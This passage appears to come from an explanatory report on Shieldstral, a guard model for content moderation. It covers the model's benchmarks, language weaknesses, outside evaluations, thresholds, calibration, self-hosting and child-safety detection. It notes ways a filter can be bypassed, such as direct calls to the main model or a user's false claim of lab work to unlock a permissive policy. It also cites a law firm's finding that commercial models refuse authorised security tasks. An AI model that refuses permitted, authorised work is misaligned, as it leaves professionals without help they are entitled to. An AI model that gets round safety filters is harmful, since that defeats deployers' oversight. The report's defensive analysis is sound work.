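| Nemotron 3.5 (4B) | 83.3% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 69.1% | 72.9% | 56.8% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.7% | 56.6% | 45.3% |

Shieldstral and the OpenAI model have the same average, but Shieldstral scores higher on seven of the 15 results and lower on eight. It leads by the most on the replies in Aegis v2 (87.2% against 75.2%) and trails by the most on the prompts in RTP-LX, a toxicity dataset in 28 languages (70.3% against 83.9%).

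Shieldstral's lead over Qwen3Guard is small, at 0.9 points, and depends on how Mistral scored Qwen3Guard, which can label content "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. Mistral scored it once counting controversial content as unsafe and once counting it as safe, then averaged the two scores. A deployer would choose whichever setting suited its product, which could close the gap.

Shieldstral averaged 83.8% on images, compared with 77.6% for OmniGuard-7B, a guard model that reasons before it gives a label. Most of the lead comes from two of the three datasets.

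| Image dataset | Shieldstral | OmniGuard-7B | LlavaGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | 97.7% | 88.5% | 69.5% |
| UnsafeBench | 81.8% | 72.6% | 63.9% |
| LlavaGuard | 72.0% | 71.7% | 81.4% |

LlavaGuard-7B scored highest on the LlavaGuard dataset, as expected, since the two were built together. Mistral used only the images from that dataset that were still available. Only VLGuard pairs images with text, so the average better reflects accuracy on images alone than on posts where a caption matters.

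Shieldstral also detects refusals well, scoring between 89.5% and 94.6% on three datasets. GPT-OSS-Safeguard was ahead on all three, by 0.3 to 3.6 points.

### Is it really competing with a model seven times larger?

In its announcement, Mistral wrote both that Shieldstral "outperforms" models up to seven times its size and that it "matches" them. The only model of that size in the tests, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, has the same average as Shieldstral on text, which supports "matches". Shieldstral outperforms it only on some datasets.

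The ratio of seven compares total parameters, but the OpenAI model activates only a small part of its network for each token. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) counted the active parameters and estimated how much computation each model needed to judge one item. They work for Reflection, which has released a rival guard model.

| Model and setting | Total parameters | Active per token | Tokens written per item | Computing per item (trillion operations) |
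|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 3.43 billion | 1 | 19.9 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, high effort | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 1,758 | 29.9 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, low effort | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 146 | 14.6 |

(Shieldstral's active count is higher than its total only because Mistral rounds the total down to 3 billion.) The two models need almost the same amount of computing per token. On high effort, the setting Mistral used, the OpenAI model writes an average of 1,758 tokens before it finishes, so it needs 1.5 times as much computing as Shieldstral, not seven times. On low effort, it needs less than Shieldstral.

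Those totals understate the difference in speed. A model can read a long message all at once but has to write its reasoning one token at a time, so a customer would wait much longer for the OpenAI model's verdict. The OpenAI model also needs enough memory to hold all 21 billion of its parameters. Shieldstral's main advantages are therefore a shorter wait and lower memory use, and "7x" exaggerates how much computing it saves.

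### The adaptability test

Ordinary safety datasets don't show whether a model can apply a new rule, so Mistral built a test for this. It has 52 narrow categories, such as kidnapping, phishing and voter suppression, grouped into 26 subcategories and 12 broad classes. Someone at Mistral wrote one fixed question for each of these 90 groups.

A language model then rewrote a harmless text twice, once to break the rule in question and once to break only a neighbouring rule. In an invented example, the rule in question covers physical violence and the neighbouring rule covers kidnapping.

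| Text | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "He punched his brother until he stopped moving." | "Does this message contain physical violence or assault?" | Yes |
| "They won't let her leave the house until her family pays." | "Does this message contain physical violence or assault?" | No |

Both texts describe something harmful, so a guard model that flags anything harmful will get every "yes" right and every "no" wrong. With equal numbers of each, its F1 would be about 67%. The baseline for the results is therefore 67% rather than zero.

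GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored 94.1%, Nemotron 3.5 91.8% and Shieldstral 91.3%. The first two reasoned at length before answering, whereas Shieldstral produced one token. Fixed-taxonomy models did much worse, but that comparison is not very informative because they can't take the question into account.

Scores vary a good deal by category. Shieldstral reached 98.6% on animal cruelty and 95.3% on terrorism but only 77.9% on identity deception, where OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored 96.0%. The OpenAI model was weak in other categories, such as defamation, where it scored 67.6% against Shieldstral's 91.9%. Shieldstral scored 93.3% on privacy, which had only two categories in its training taxonomy, and almost the same on hate and harassment, which had 15. Having so few privacy categories in training doesn't seem to have hurt its privacy score much, although it scored lower, at 87.5%, on doxxing (publishing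 someone's personal details to harm them).

#### Why the test may flatter Shieldstral

Mistral made the test in much the same way as it made 4.4 million of the training samples, so Shieldstral, unlike competing models, was trained on data similar to the test.

Mistral also made the categories easy to separate by giving them concrete names, allowing no overlap between neighbouring categories, and discarding any sample that a second language model labelled differently. Real complaints often fall between two rules, and real rules have exceptions, but the test has few such cases.

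Mistral took several steps to limit the advantage. It designed the 52 test categories from scratch. None matches a training category exactly, though ten of the 12 broad classes have a rough counterpart. For instance, the training data divided sexual content by how explicit it was, while the test has separate categories for assault and harassment. Mistral also used different language models and different starting texts.

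One comparison suggests these steps worked. Shieldstral scored 88.7% on the validation set, which came from the same language models as its training data, and 91.3% on the test set, which did not. If it had mainly learned those models' style, it should have scored higher on the validation set than on the test set. But the two sets may differ in difficulty, so this is only weak evidence.

A more basic limitation is that each pair in the test keeps the question fixed and changes the text, while deployers often need the same content judged differently under two policies. Song and colleagues tested this with images, and it proved much harder. On their measure of reversals, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6 out of 100, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 45.5, and ShieldGemma 2, which Mistral counts as policy-adaptive, scored 4.5. Mistral trained Shieldstral on such reversals, using several questions about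 each text, but its 91.3% figure doesn't measure them.

### Prompts in other languages

Shieldstral is much less accurate on prompts in some languages than in others. The table combines two multilingual datasets, PolyGuard and RTP-LX, and shows the best score by any of the ten models in Mistral's comparison.

| Language | Prompts: Shieldstral | Prompts: best model | Replies: Shieldstral | Replies: best model |
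|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.4% | 91.4% | 88.4% | 89.3% |
| French | 85.6% | 87.9% | 87.7% | 88.0% |
| Chinese | 83.5% | 87.7% | 82.8% | 83.9% |
| Arabic | 77.9% | 85.6% | 87.1% | 88.6% |
| Indonesian | 55.5% | 78.5% | 94.1% | 97.4% |
| Languages not listed separately | 68.7% | 83.7% | 88.5% | 90.3% |

An F1 of 55.5% is poor. At that score, if Shieldstral never flagged a harmless Indonesian prompt, it would be catching only 38% of the violations. Indonesian isn't among the twelve languages Mistral supports, but Arabic is. Mistral also supports German, Portuguese and Dutch but gives no separate figures for them, so anyone deploying Shieldstral in German has to run their own test.

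Shieldstral scored 94.1% on Indonesian replies, so it can evidently read the language. The prompts themselves must cause part of the problem, and most of the problem seems to come from those in RTP-LX. Shieldstral scored 70.3% on RTP-LX's prompts, against 86.1% for Nemotron 3.5. On PolyGuard's prompts, which cover 17 languages, it scored 84.6%, the highest of any model on the model card. Mistral notes the weakness in Arabic, Indonesian and less common languages but doesn't explain why it affects only prompts.

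This is the clearest example of the uneven reliability that Mistral warns about in the model card. Mistral also lists disguised text and very long documents as weaknesses there, but gives no figures for either.

### Outside results on the same datasets

Ovalle's team at Reflection and He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Renmin University of China have both run Shieldstral on some of the public datasets that Mistral used. The Renmin group, which has built a guard model called JudiAct, reports its results in *Guarding with Judgment*. Neither group gains anything if Shieldstral does well, which makes their agreement with Mistral more convincing.

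On WildGuardTest, a dataset of English prompts and replies, He and colleagues measured an F1 of 88.8% for prompts and 79.8% for replies. Mistral reported 88.1% and 80.4%. Ovalle and colleagues tried to reproduce ten of Mistral's text results and came within about two points on eight. They gave every model Reflection's own policy instead of questions suited to each dataset, which probably explains the two exceptions.

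He and colleagues also averaged yes/no results over WildGuardTest and two datasets that include images. Shieldstral scored highest of the eight models that could handle all three, with 76.1%, ahead of JudiAct's 74.6%. Its results on images were more mixed than in Mistral's own tests. On the prompts in SPA-VL, which pair a question with a picture, Shieldstral scored 68.1%, while GuardReasoner-VL-Eco-3B, a model of about the same size that reasons before answering, scored 84.3%. Mistral's comparison included neither the dataset nor that model.

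### How closely it follows someone else's policy

Reflection's rerun also incidentally shows how far Shieldstral adapts. The policy has 14 categories of harm and is narrower than the definitions behind some of the datasets. Ovalle and colleagues had two general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, look for items whose original label conflicted with the policy, and removed those that both models flagged.

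HarmBench is the easiest set to analyse because all 239 of its requests are harmful, so the number each model flagged can be calculated from its F1 score. The two judges found that the policy allowed 100 of the 239.

| Guard model | Flagged, of the 139 that the policy forbids | Flagged, of the 100 that it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 129 | 29 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 131 | 3 |
| Iris Content Guard | 138 | 13 |

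In Mistral's own test, which used a question suited to the dataset, Shieldstral scored 99.4% on HarmBench prompts, flagging all but about three. Under Reflection's policy, it let through 71 of the 100 permitted requests. So it adapted to the policy, but the OpenAI model followed the policy more closely.

The other datasets show the same pattern. Removing the conflicting items raised GPT-OSS-Safeguard's average on requests by about 16 points, because it had been marked wrong for following the policy. Shieldstral's average rose by only 5.5 points, from 81.9% to 87.4%. Its verdicts had matched the original labels even where the policy did not, which suggests that it relies partly on the definitions in its training data. Reflection's prompt may also have contributed. Shieldstral generated one token per item, so it must have answered a single broad question about all 14 categories, whereas Mistral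 recommends a separate question for each policy.

Reflection's main test was harder for every guard model. It has 3,195 requests and 4,338 replies in English, and deliberately includes borderline requests, some acceptable and some not. Shieldstral received the policy and used a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | F1 on requests | F1 on replies | Harmful requests caught at a 5% limit | Harmful replies caught at a 5% limit |
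|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 89.0% | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 80.3% | 46.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 76.5% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 35.4% |
| Shieldstral | 73.5% | 71.0% | 40.4% | 65.7% |

For the last two columns, Ovalle and colleagues raised or lowered each model's threshold until it flagged no more than 5% of the safe items. Under this limit, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS-Safeguard miss many more violations in replies. Their scores cluster near 0 and 1 after they reason to a verdict, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. Shieldstral catches no fewer violations in replies, where it already flagged under 5% of the safe ones. On requests, the limit reduces the share of harmful ones it catches from about 70% to 40.4%, because it flagged 17.4% of the safe ones at its usual threshold.

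Iris Content Guard's lead should be discounted because Reflection built the test and trained the model on the same policy that defines the right answers. The same objection applies to Mistral's adaptability test, but it is stronger here because the categories are identical. DeepSeek's result is harder to dismiss because, like Shieldstral, its model received the policy only in its instructions. DeepSeek's model used about 2.6 times as much computing as Shieldstral.

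### Random posts from Bluesky

The worst result for Shieldstral comes from researchers at institutions in Germany and France who have no guard model of their own. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and labelled them by hand according to its rules. They did this without professional moderators, but two of them agreed closely on the labels before a third settled the disputes.

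A quarter of the posts were a random sample of everything on the network, and only 2.7% of these broke a rule. For each post, the researchers put the full Bluesky policy in Shieldstral's Instruct field and asked ten questions, one for each kind of violation. They counted the post as flagged if any of the ten scores exceeded 0.5. The table shows the results for the random posts. The third and last columns are calculated from the published figures.

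| System | Violations caught | Harmless posts flagged | F1 on random posts | F1 if half the posts were violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 96% | 33% | 13% | 84% |
| Mistral's general-purpose model | 88% | 8% | 35% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 4, with Bluesky's policy | 50% | 6% | 24% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67% | 1–2% | 60% | 80% |
| Bluesky's own system | 12% | 0% | 22% | 22% |

Shieldstral missed almost no violations but flagged a third of the harmless posts. Most of the gap between its F1 of 13% and Mistral's figure of 84.9% comes from the proportion of posts that were violations. If half the posts had been violations and Shieldstral had made mistakes at the same rates, its F1 would have been about 84%, higher than Gemini's. On the 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, most of which broke a rule, it scored 91%, the same as Mistral's general-purpose model.

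The set-up probably explains some of the false alarms, though the mix doesn't. Each post was checked with ten questions, so a harmless post had ten chances to be flagged. If each question wrongly flagged 4% of harmless posts, and the mistakes were independent, about 34% of those posts would be flagged at least once. The long policy may also have caused errors, because the prompt included the rules on nudity and self-harm even when the question was about rudeness. The researchers didn't try a higher threshold.

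Some of the excess is probably real. Reflection found the same tendency on requests with a different policy and a single question. In the Bluesky study, Shieldstral also flagged 7% of posts from verified organisations such as universities and news outlets, though none of these posts broke a rule. Mistral's general-purpose model flagged under 2%.

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that guard models do no better at this job than general-purpose ones. Their results support that for the models they tested, but don't show that training Shieldstral as a guard model made it worse. They describe the general-purpose model as Shieldstral's base, but the one they list has 24 billion parameters, and Shieldstral was built from a model with 3 billion.

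### Decisions with more than two outcomes

He and colleagues gave Shieldstral a task Mistral had not designed it for. Suppose someone asks an assistant the way to the lift and attaches a photo showing flames and smoke. Answering normally could get them killed and refusing would leave them without help, so the assistant should warn them and direct them to a safer way out. The researchers therefore defined four actions (allow, warn, review and refuse) and used them to label 2,371 requests and 2,903 replies.

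Because Shieldstral can answer only yes or no, they asked it about each action in turn and took the action with the strongest "yes". They scored the models by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the four actions with equal weight.

| Model | Requests, four actions | Replies, four actions | Requests, two outcomes | Replies, two outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudiAct | 75.3% | 71.2% | 88.1% | 87.7% |
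| Qwen3-VL-4B | 43.8% | 42.5% | 69.4% | 73.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 34.5% | 37.1% | 77.5% | 81.0% |
| Shieldstral | 22.0% | 19.7% | 79.2% | 74.5% |

On replies, a program that always chose "allow" would have scored 19.8%, slightly more than Shieldstral. The method assumes that scores for different questions, such as "should this be refused?" and "does this need a warning?", are comparable, but nothing in Shieldstral's training made them so. When the researchers asked only whether the assistant should go ahead or hold back (the last two columns), Shieldstral was competitive again. Deployers who want several outcomes would do better to ask it about violations and let their own software choose the action, as the pharmacy does.

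This test also favors JudiAct, since its makers wrote the test and trained JudiAct on the same four actions. But He and colleagues also tried the guard models in front of an assistant, Qwen3-VL-4B, on nine public benchmarks. Shieldstral raised the average score for the delivered answers from 72.3% to 76.6%, and JudiAct raised it to 78.9%. All of Shieldstral's gain came from the five benchmarks about suppressing harmful answers. On the other four, where an answer also had to be useful or fit the situation, Shieldstral lowered the average from 67.2% to 65.6%.

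One of those four, MSSBench, pairs the same request with a safe scene and an unsafe one. Guessing would score 50%. Shieldstral barely raised the assistant's score, from 57.3% without a guard model to 57.7%. This may be because Mistral's training rule for pictures with text ignores dangers that arise only from the combination.

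## Running Shieldstral on your own hardware

Shieldstral fits on one 16 GB graphics processor (GPU) because Mistral stores each of its 3.8 billion parameters in 16 bits, or two bytes:

3.8 billion × 2 bytes = 7.6 GB

The other 8 GB or so holds the server software and the model's intermediate results, which need more space when messages are long or when the server checks many at once. Mistral AI's tutorial runs the model on a T4, a 16 GB card that Nvidia introduced in 2018. A deployer that also runs its own main model needs separate memory for that model.

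### Speed

Because Shieldstral writes only one token, its speed depends almost entirely on how fast the hardware can process the input. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on another guard model, reports a median of about 14.7 milliseconds per item for Shieldstral and 152.7 for Qwen3Guard-8B. These times depend on the researchers' server setup, so the ratio of about one to ten is more useful than either figure.

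Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* recommends that checks finish within 50 to 200 milliseconds so that users don't notice them. At 14.7 milliseconds each, ten questions about one message would take about 147 milliseconds even if the server handled them one after another.

Without a GPU, the model is too slow for live chat. *Running Mistral's Shieldstral on CPU with .NET* (Rafael, 2026) describes a version that the software company Curiosity built for ordinary processors. On a four-core machine, one check took 11.6 seconds. The system message is the same in every request, so processing it once and reusing the result cut the time to 7.1 seconds. Rafael recommends this version, which handles only text, for background work such as reviewing stored documents.

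Phones fall between the two. The LiteRT community converted Shieldstral to run on Google's LiteRT-LM software and timed it on an iPhone 17 Pro. A verdict on a short text, with a request of 95 tokens including the question, took about 2.8 seconds the first time and 1.8 seconds after that. The phone read about 56 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token request would take around 18 seconds.

Checking an image took between 10.2 and 11.7 seconds, because the converted model turns each image into 420 tokens. Checking text took 1.8 seconds, but that returns only a "yes" or "no". To get a score, the software has to process the request twice, which takes about 3.6 seconds. It can't score images, so an app that checks photographs this way can't adjust a threshold and can only reword its question.

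### What compression changes

To fit the model on a phone, the LiteRT community stored most of its numbers in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16, a technique called quantization. It then compared the compressed versions' verdicts with those of the original model. The text test used the same 200 items as the test of a broad question described earlier, and the image test used 100 pictures. (A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.)

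| Version | Input | File size | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | Text | 2.20 GiB | 4 or 5 of 200 |
| 8-bit | Text | 3.71 GiB | 3 to 5 of 200 |
| 4-bit with image support | Text and images | 2.78 GB | 3 of 100 images |

The LiteRT community ran the original at 32 bits per number for this comparison. Rounding to 16 bits, the format Mistral publishes, changed two verdicts by itself, so further compression added only one to three changes. Every text verdict that changed had an original score between about 0.33 and 0.67. The 8-bit version was no more accurate than the 4-bit one and is too large for an iPhone app, so the community recommends 4 bits.

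Compression can matter more to a deployer whose threshold isn't 0.5. The online pharmacy from the earlier example flags possible self-harm at 0.3, and its customer's message about sleeping tablets scored 0.38. The LiteRT community published a formula for how scores shift in the 8-bit version on an ordinary processor. By that formula, the message would score about 0.27, which is below the threshold, so the pharmacist wouldn't see it.

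Changing the processor shifted scores more than changing the number of bits per weight. Running the same 8-bit weights on a CPU instead of a GPU changed the gap between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" by an average of 1.2, enough to move a score of 0.5 to 0.77 or 0.23. Deployers should therefore choose their threshold on the hardware and software they will use.

The Hugging Face user sahilchachra, who published a 4-bit version for Apple computers, found that the desktop program LM Studio accepts images but doesn't pass them to the model. The verdict stayed the same when the picture was changed or removed. Someone who tried only harmless photographs would get the expected "no" each time and might conclude that the filter was working, so any test should include content that the filter ought to flag.

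LiteRT-LM stretches every image into a square, which lowered F1 by 8.5 points in the community's test. Adding borders to make the images square beforehand reduced the loss to 3 points.

### What self-hosting saves and what it costs

Deployers who run Shieldstral themselves pay no fee per message, but hosted moderation is cheap. The table shows three alternatives from Mistral AI's *Pricing* as of the end of August 2026.

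| Hosted option | Price | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Moderation 2 | Free | Mistral, in eleven categories |
| Classifier based on Ministral 3B, trained on the customer's examples | $1 per million training tokens, $2 a month for storage and $0.10 per million tokens checked | The customer, through its examples |
| Ministral 3 (3B), a general-purpose model | $0.10 per million tokens | The customer, in a prompt |

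Mistral used to charge $0.10 per million tokens for the version of moderation described in its *Mistral Moderation* (2024), the same rate as the two paid options above.

Suppose a shop checks 10,000 messages a day, and each request is 300 tokens including the question. That comes to 3 million tokens a day, which costs 30 cents at $0.10 per million. If a GPU server costs $10 a day (an invented but modest figure), the shop would need to send about 333,000 requests a day before running its own model became cheaper. If it asked ten questions about each message, each in a separate request, that would be about 33,000 messages a day. Few small deployers will save money by running Shieldstral, and none will save any compared with the free service.

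The stronger reasons to self-host are privacy and control over the rules and the model version. Some deployers can't use a hosted service. Rafael writes that Curiosity's software often runs at sites with no outbound network connection.

In return, the deployer has to do work that a host would otherwise do, such as maintaining the server, installing security updates and planning for when it fails. Updating the server software can shift the scores, so the deployer also has to keep a set of labelled messages and run the model on them again after each change. Mistral says it is still working on Shieldstral's language coverage and its reliability on long documents, so deployers will probably have new versions to test as well.

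Appeals also take staff time. Shieldstral gives no reasons, so a moderator handling a complaint has to read the message and make a fresh decision. The moderator can do this better if the software has recorded the score, the exact question, the threshold and the model version. These records contain some of the most sensitive messages the deployer receives, so the deployer has to limit who can read them and decide when to delete them.

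### An application with two policies

In his tutorial, Markus Eisele builds a working system called BoundaryDesk, a small Java service with one entrance for public customer support and another for a company's own security researchers. The same main model answers at both, but each entrance has its own policy.

Suppose a researcher asks for a plan to simulate credential stuffing in an isolated training lab. Credential stuffing is an attack that tries stolen passwords on many accounts. BoundaryDesk puts the request in Shieldstral's Document field, describes an internal assistant for authorised engineers in the Instruct field, and uses the Query field to ask whether the request is unsafe for that assistant. If the score is below the threshold, the main model writes the plan. Shieldstral then checks the reply before the researcher sees it.

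When the same request comes through the public entrance, Shieldstral scores it under the support policy, so the score can differ. The software has to choose the policy based on the entrance and the user's login. If it relied on the text of the message, anyone could get the more permissive policy by claiming to work in a lab.

The check on the reply would matter if the researcher's harmless request led to a plan aimed at a real website. BoundaryDesk uses the LangChain4j framework, which can retry when a reply fails the check, with or without giving the main model new instructions. A retry may produce a useful answer, but the user has to wait for another reply and another check.

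BoundaryDesk runs Shieldstral locally but reaches its main model through Mistral's API, so only blocked requests stay inside the company.

Eisele keeps the thresholds in configuration files, so a company can change them without rewriting the program. A separate endpoint returns the raw score for any text, which helps when choosing a threshold. The project also includes tests that run without a GPU, which can check that the program blocks a message with a high score. Checking whether a message gets a high score requires the real model, and the project includes a small set of examples for that.

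#### If the filter is down

The tutorial also includes a setting for how the system responds to an outage. It can "fail closed", blocking messages it can't check, or "fail open", letting them through. Splunk advises choosing between these before an outage and failing closed for safety-critical checks. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) likewise recommends that the application stop safely and log the failure instead of sending unchecked replies.

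Failing closed can also leave a customer in danger without help, if the pharmacy's filter fails at night and its assistant shows only an error message. The pharmacy could show a crisis line's number and pass the conversation to a person. It could also switch to Mistral's free moderation service until its own server recovers, though Mistral would then receive the messages and the categories would be broader.

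The software also has to detect the failure quickly. By default, BoundaryDesk waits up to 60 seconds for Shieldstral to respond, which is a long time in a chat. A deployer with a fast GPU could shorten the limit to a second or two.

LangChain4j's checks apply only when a program uses the framework's higher-level "AI Services", so messages bypass the filter if the program calls the main model directly. AI in Testing Daily gives the example of a background task that does this, and recommends denying all direct calls. BoundaryDesk could do so by giving the key for Mistral's API only to the part of the program that runs the checks.

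### When violations are rare

The LiteRT community's test also shows how many false alarms a deployer might face. The compressed model caught about 96 of the 100 unsafe items with a precision of about 0.78, so it flagged about 123 items in total (96 / 0.78). The other 27 were false alarms, or 27% of the 100 safe items. The original model's results work out to 30 false alarms, so compression wasn't the cause.

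If 1% of a service's 10,000 messages are unsafe and the error rates stay the same, the numbers look very different:

| | Unsafe | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged | 96 | About 2,700 |
| Not flagged | 4 | About 7,200 |

About 3.4% of the flagged messages would be violations. At two minutes per message, staff would spend about 90 hours reading harmless messages to find the 96 that broke a rule. If recall stayed the same, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 27% to about 1% for half of the flagged messages to be violations.

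Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high for a busy service. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on choosing thresholds, gives the example of an email filter that, at this rate, sends 500 legitimate messages a day to analysts. When violations are rare, the workload depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate rather than recall.

Real traffic may produce fewer false alarms than the test. Safe items in a moderation dataset often resemble violations, whereas most messages to a shop are about parcels and refunds. The test also used one broad question, "Is this content unsafe?", and with a narrower question the model should flag fewer unrelated messages.

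But a deployer can't count on an improvement. Shieldstral flagged a third of the harmless posts in Majumdar and colleagues' random sample from Bluesky. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreak attempts, warns that a threshold chosen on curated harmless prompts may give a very different false-alarm rate on real users' messages. Recall can also change, such as when many customers write in Arabic, one of Shieldstral's weaker languages for prompts.

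Asking more questions adds false alarms, as it probably did in the Bluesky test. Even if each check wrongly flags only 2% of harmless messages, the share flagged by at least one of ten independent checks is:

1 - 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%

Several checks may wrongly flag the same odd message, which would bring the total share of harmless messages flagged below 18%. If the checks' mistakes were independent, each could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of harmless messages to keep the total at 2%. A deployer with ten rules needs much stricter thresholds than a deployer with one, or a second stage that examines flagged messages more carefully.

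### Choosing a threshold on one's own data

A deployer can start by running Shieldstral without letting it block anything. The software records each score, and staff label a random sample of the messages. They should do this without seeing the scores, which might influence their judgement. AI in Testing Daily recommends including borderline messages and longer risky conversations in this trial, as well as obviously safe ones.

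The random sample shows how often harmless messages get high scores. It is a poor measure of recall, because if 1% of messages are violations, a sample of 1,000 contains only about ten. Staff can add more violations from users' reports and old complaints. Taking them only from messages that Shieldstral has already flagged would leave out the violations it missed and make recall look better than it is.

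The next step is to decide how many false alarms the staff can handle. If the pharmacy gets 2,000 messages a day and its pharmacist has time for 20 false alarms, the limit is 1%. With 1,000 harmless messages in the sample, the pharmacy can sort them from lowest to highest score and set the threshold at the 991st score. This leaves nine messages above the threshold instead of the ten that 1% would allow, to compensate for the limited sample size.

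This method is a simple form of conformal calibration. In tests with a target of 1%, *ConformalGuard* found that conformal calibration kept false alarms within the limit, while the alternatives missed the target by 1.2 percentage points on average. The guarantee holds only if future messages resemble the sample. If the pharmacy starts selling a new kind of medicine and customers ask about it in new ways, the pharmacy needs to collect a new sample.

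The pharmacy then has to check how many violations it would miss at this threshold. If it would miss too many, it can reword the question, add staff or accept more false alarms. *Safety-Flag* compares moderators with a formula that also works for comparing two thresholds:

cost = (1 - π) × F + π × λ × M

Here π is the share of messages that are violations, F is the share of harmless messages the filter flags, and M is the share of violations it misses. λ is how bad a missed violation is relative to a false alarm.

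Suppose 1% of messages are violations. At a low threshold, the filter flags 27% of harmless messages and misses 4% of violations, as in the LiteRT test. At a higher threshold, it flags 3% and misses 30% (invented figures). The lower threshold is better only if missing a violation is more than about 91 times as bad as a false alarm (λ > 91). A pharmacist might consider missing a possible suicide that serious, but a forum moderator probably wouldn't think the same of missing a rude comment.

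Since the answer differs between rules, each question should have its own threshold. The deployer should also test the thresholds on labelled messages that it didn't use to set them, and repeat the test whenever it changes the question, the hardware or the model.

### Is the score calibrated?

In its announcement, Mistral calls Shieldstral's output a "calibrated safety score". Scores are calibrated if they match the actual frequency of violations, so that about 80% of messages scored 0.80 are violations. The technical report, *Shieldstral*, uses the word mainly for decision boundaries suited to different datasets and does not report how well the scores match actual frequencies.

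Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting items into groups with similar scores. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) explains that a finite sample doesn't allow an exact calculation, so this grouping serves as an approximation. For yes/no scores, the expected calibration error can be written as:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |v_b - s_b|

For each group b, n_b is the number of items, v_b is the share that are violations and s_b is the average score. N is the total number of items. If a group has an average score of 0.90 but only 70% of its items are violations, its gap is 0.20. The formula averages these gaps, weighted by group size.

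*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a closely related measurement for a different guard model that, like Shieldstral, answers without reasoning. The error was 4.3%, and temperature scaling lowered it to 1.5%. Temperature scaling works like the setting T in ShieldGemma's formula, with the value chosen on labelled data. *Safety-Flag* found that it lowered the error for every model tested without changing any verdicts at the usual threshold. Mistral could publish such a measurement for Shieldstral, and deployers can make one with messages they have already labelled.

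The Bluesky results suggest that the scores are poorly calibrated for ordinary posts. Only about 7% of the posts that Shieldstral flagged in the random sample broke a rule, although each had scored above 0.5 on at least one question. With well-calibrated scores, the share should have been far higher.

A model can also be well calibrated on a test set and badly calibrated in use. Suppose half the items in a test are violations, and so are 80% of the items that score 0.80. A violation is then four times as likely as a harmless item to get that score. In traffic with one violation for every 99 harmless messages, the odds that a message scoring 0.80 is a violation are 4 to 99, or a chance of about 4%.

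A deployer can choose a good threshold even if the scores are poorly calibrated, as long as violations score higher than harmless messages. But calibration matters if staff read 0.80 as "80% certain", or if the software compares scores from different questions to decide which rule a message broke.

### Child sexual abuse material

Detecting child sexual abuse material takes more than a guard model and a well-chosen threshold. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for application developers, states that OpenAI's own moderation service is no substitute for dedicated detection tools. The same should apply to Shieldstral, which is also a general-purpose filter. Its only published result for this category is an F1 of 89.9% on generated text, which doesn't show how well it recognises images.

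OpenAI recommends perceptual hash matching for known abuse images. A program such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA computes a digital fingerprint of each upload and compares it with a list of fingerprints of those images. It can find a match even if someone has resized or compressed the picture. Organisations such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation provide the lists or a matching service.

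New images aren't on fingerprint lists, so OpenAI also points to specialised classifiers from Thorn and Google. A service needs people who can review what these tools find, a written procedure for urgent cases, and a way to report to NCMEC or a local hotline. It also has to preserve records that investigators may need. Reporting rules differ between countries.

A deployer can't tune Shieldstral for this material as it would for rude comments or self-harm, because tuning requires labelled examples and possessing such images is a crime in many countries.

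## Whether safeguards held by deployers are enough

Deployers can't guard against child abuse images with their own filters alone. Each additional harm of that kind weakens the case for leaving safeguards to deployers. None of Mistral's founders has set out that case step by step, so the version below is a reconstruction, based mostly on what Mensch said in 2023.

1. No single policy suits every product.
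2. The deployer knows the context of its product and should answer for what the product does.
3. Deployers can run adequate safeguards themselves.
4. Developers should therefore release their models' weights and leave safeguards to deployers.

The conclusion combines two recommendations that a developer could follow separately, for example by publishing a model's weights but still training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

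### Disputed speech and dangerous knowledge

A newspaper may want to publish a reader's harsh attack on a religion, while a school may not want its homework tutor to write one. Both choices are reasonable, and a developer that set one rule for both would only be imposing its own view.

Evidence from professional work also supports the first premise. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) lists security tasks, such as simulating attacks on a client's systems and analysing an attacker's tools, that commercial models regularly refuse even when the client has authorised them in writing. The firm argues that vendors set their guardrails for the median consumer, which makes them a poor fit for regulated professions.

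Ordinary deployers writing their own policies would, however, all prohibit help towards weapons that could kill thousands of people. No shop, newspaper or pharmacy needs instructions for making a virus more lethal, so a developer can withhold them without making these businesses' products less useful.

A defender of the premise can answer that although the rule may be the same everywhere, its borderline cases differ by setting. Vaccine researchers and hospital physicists who work with radioactive material ask questions that a filter could flag as dangerous. This is a real problem, but it affects a small number of specialists, and a developer could check who they are and give them wider access.

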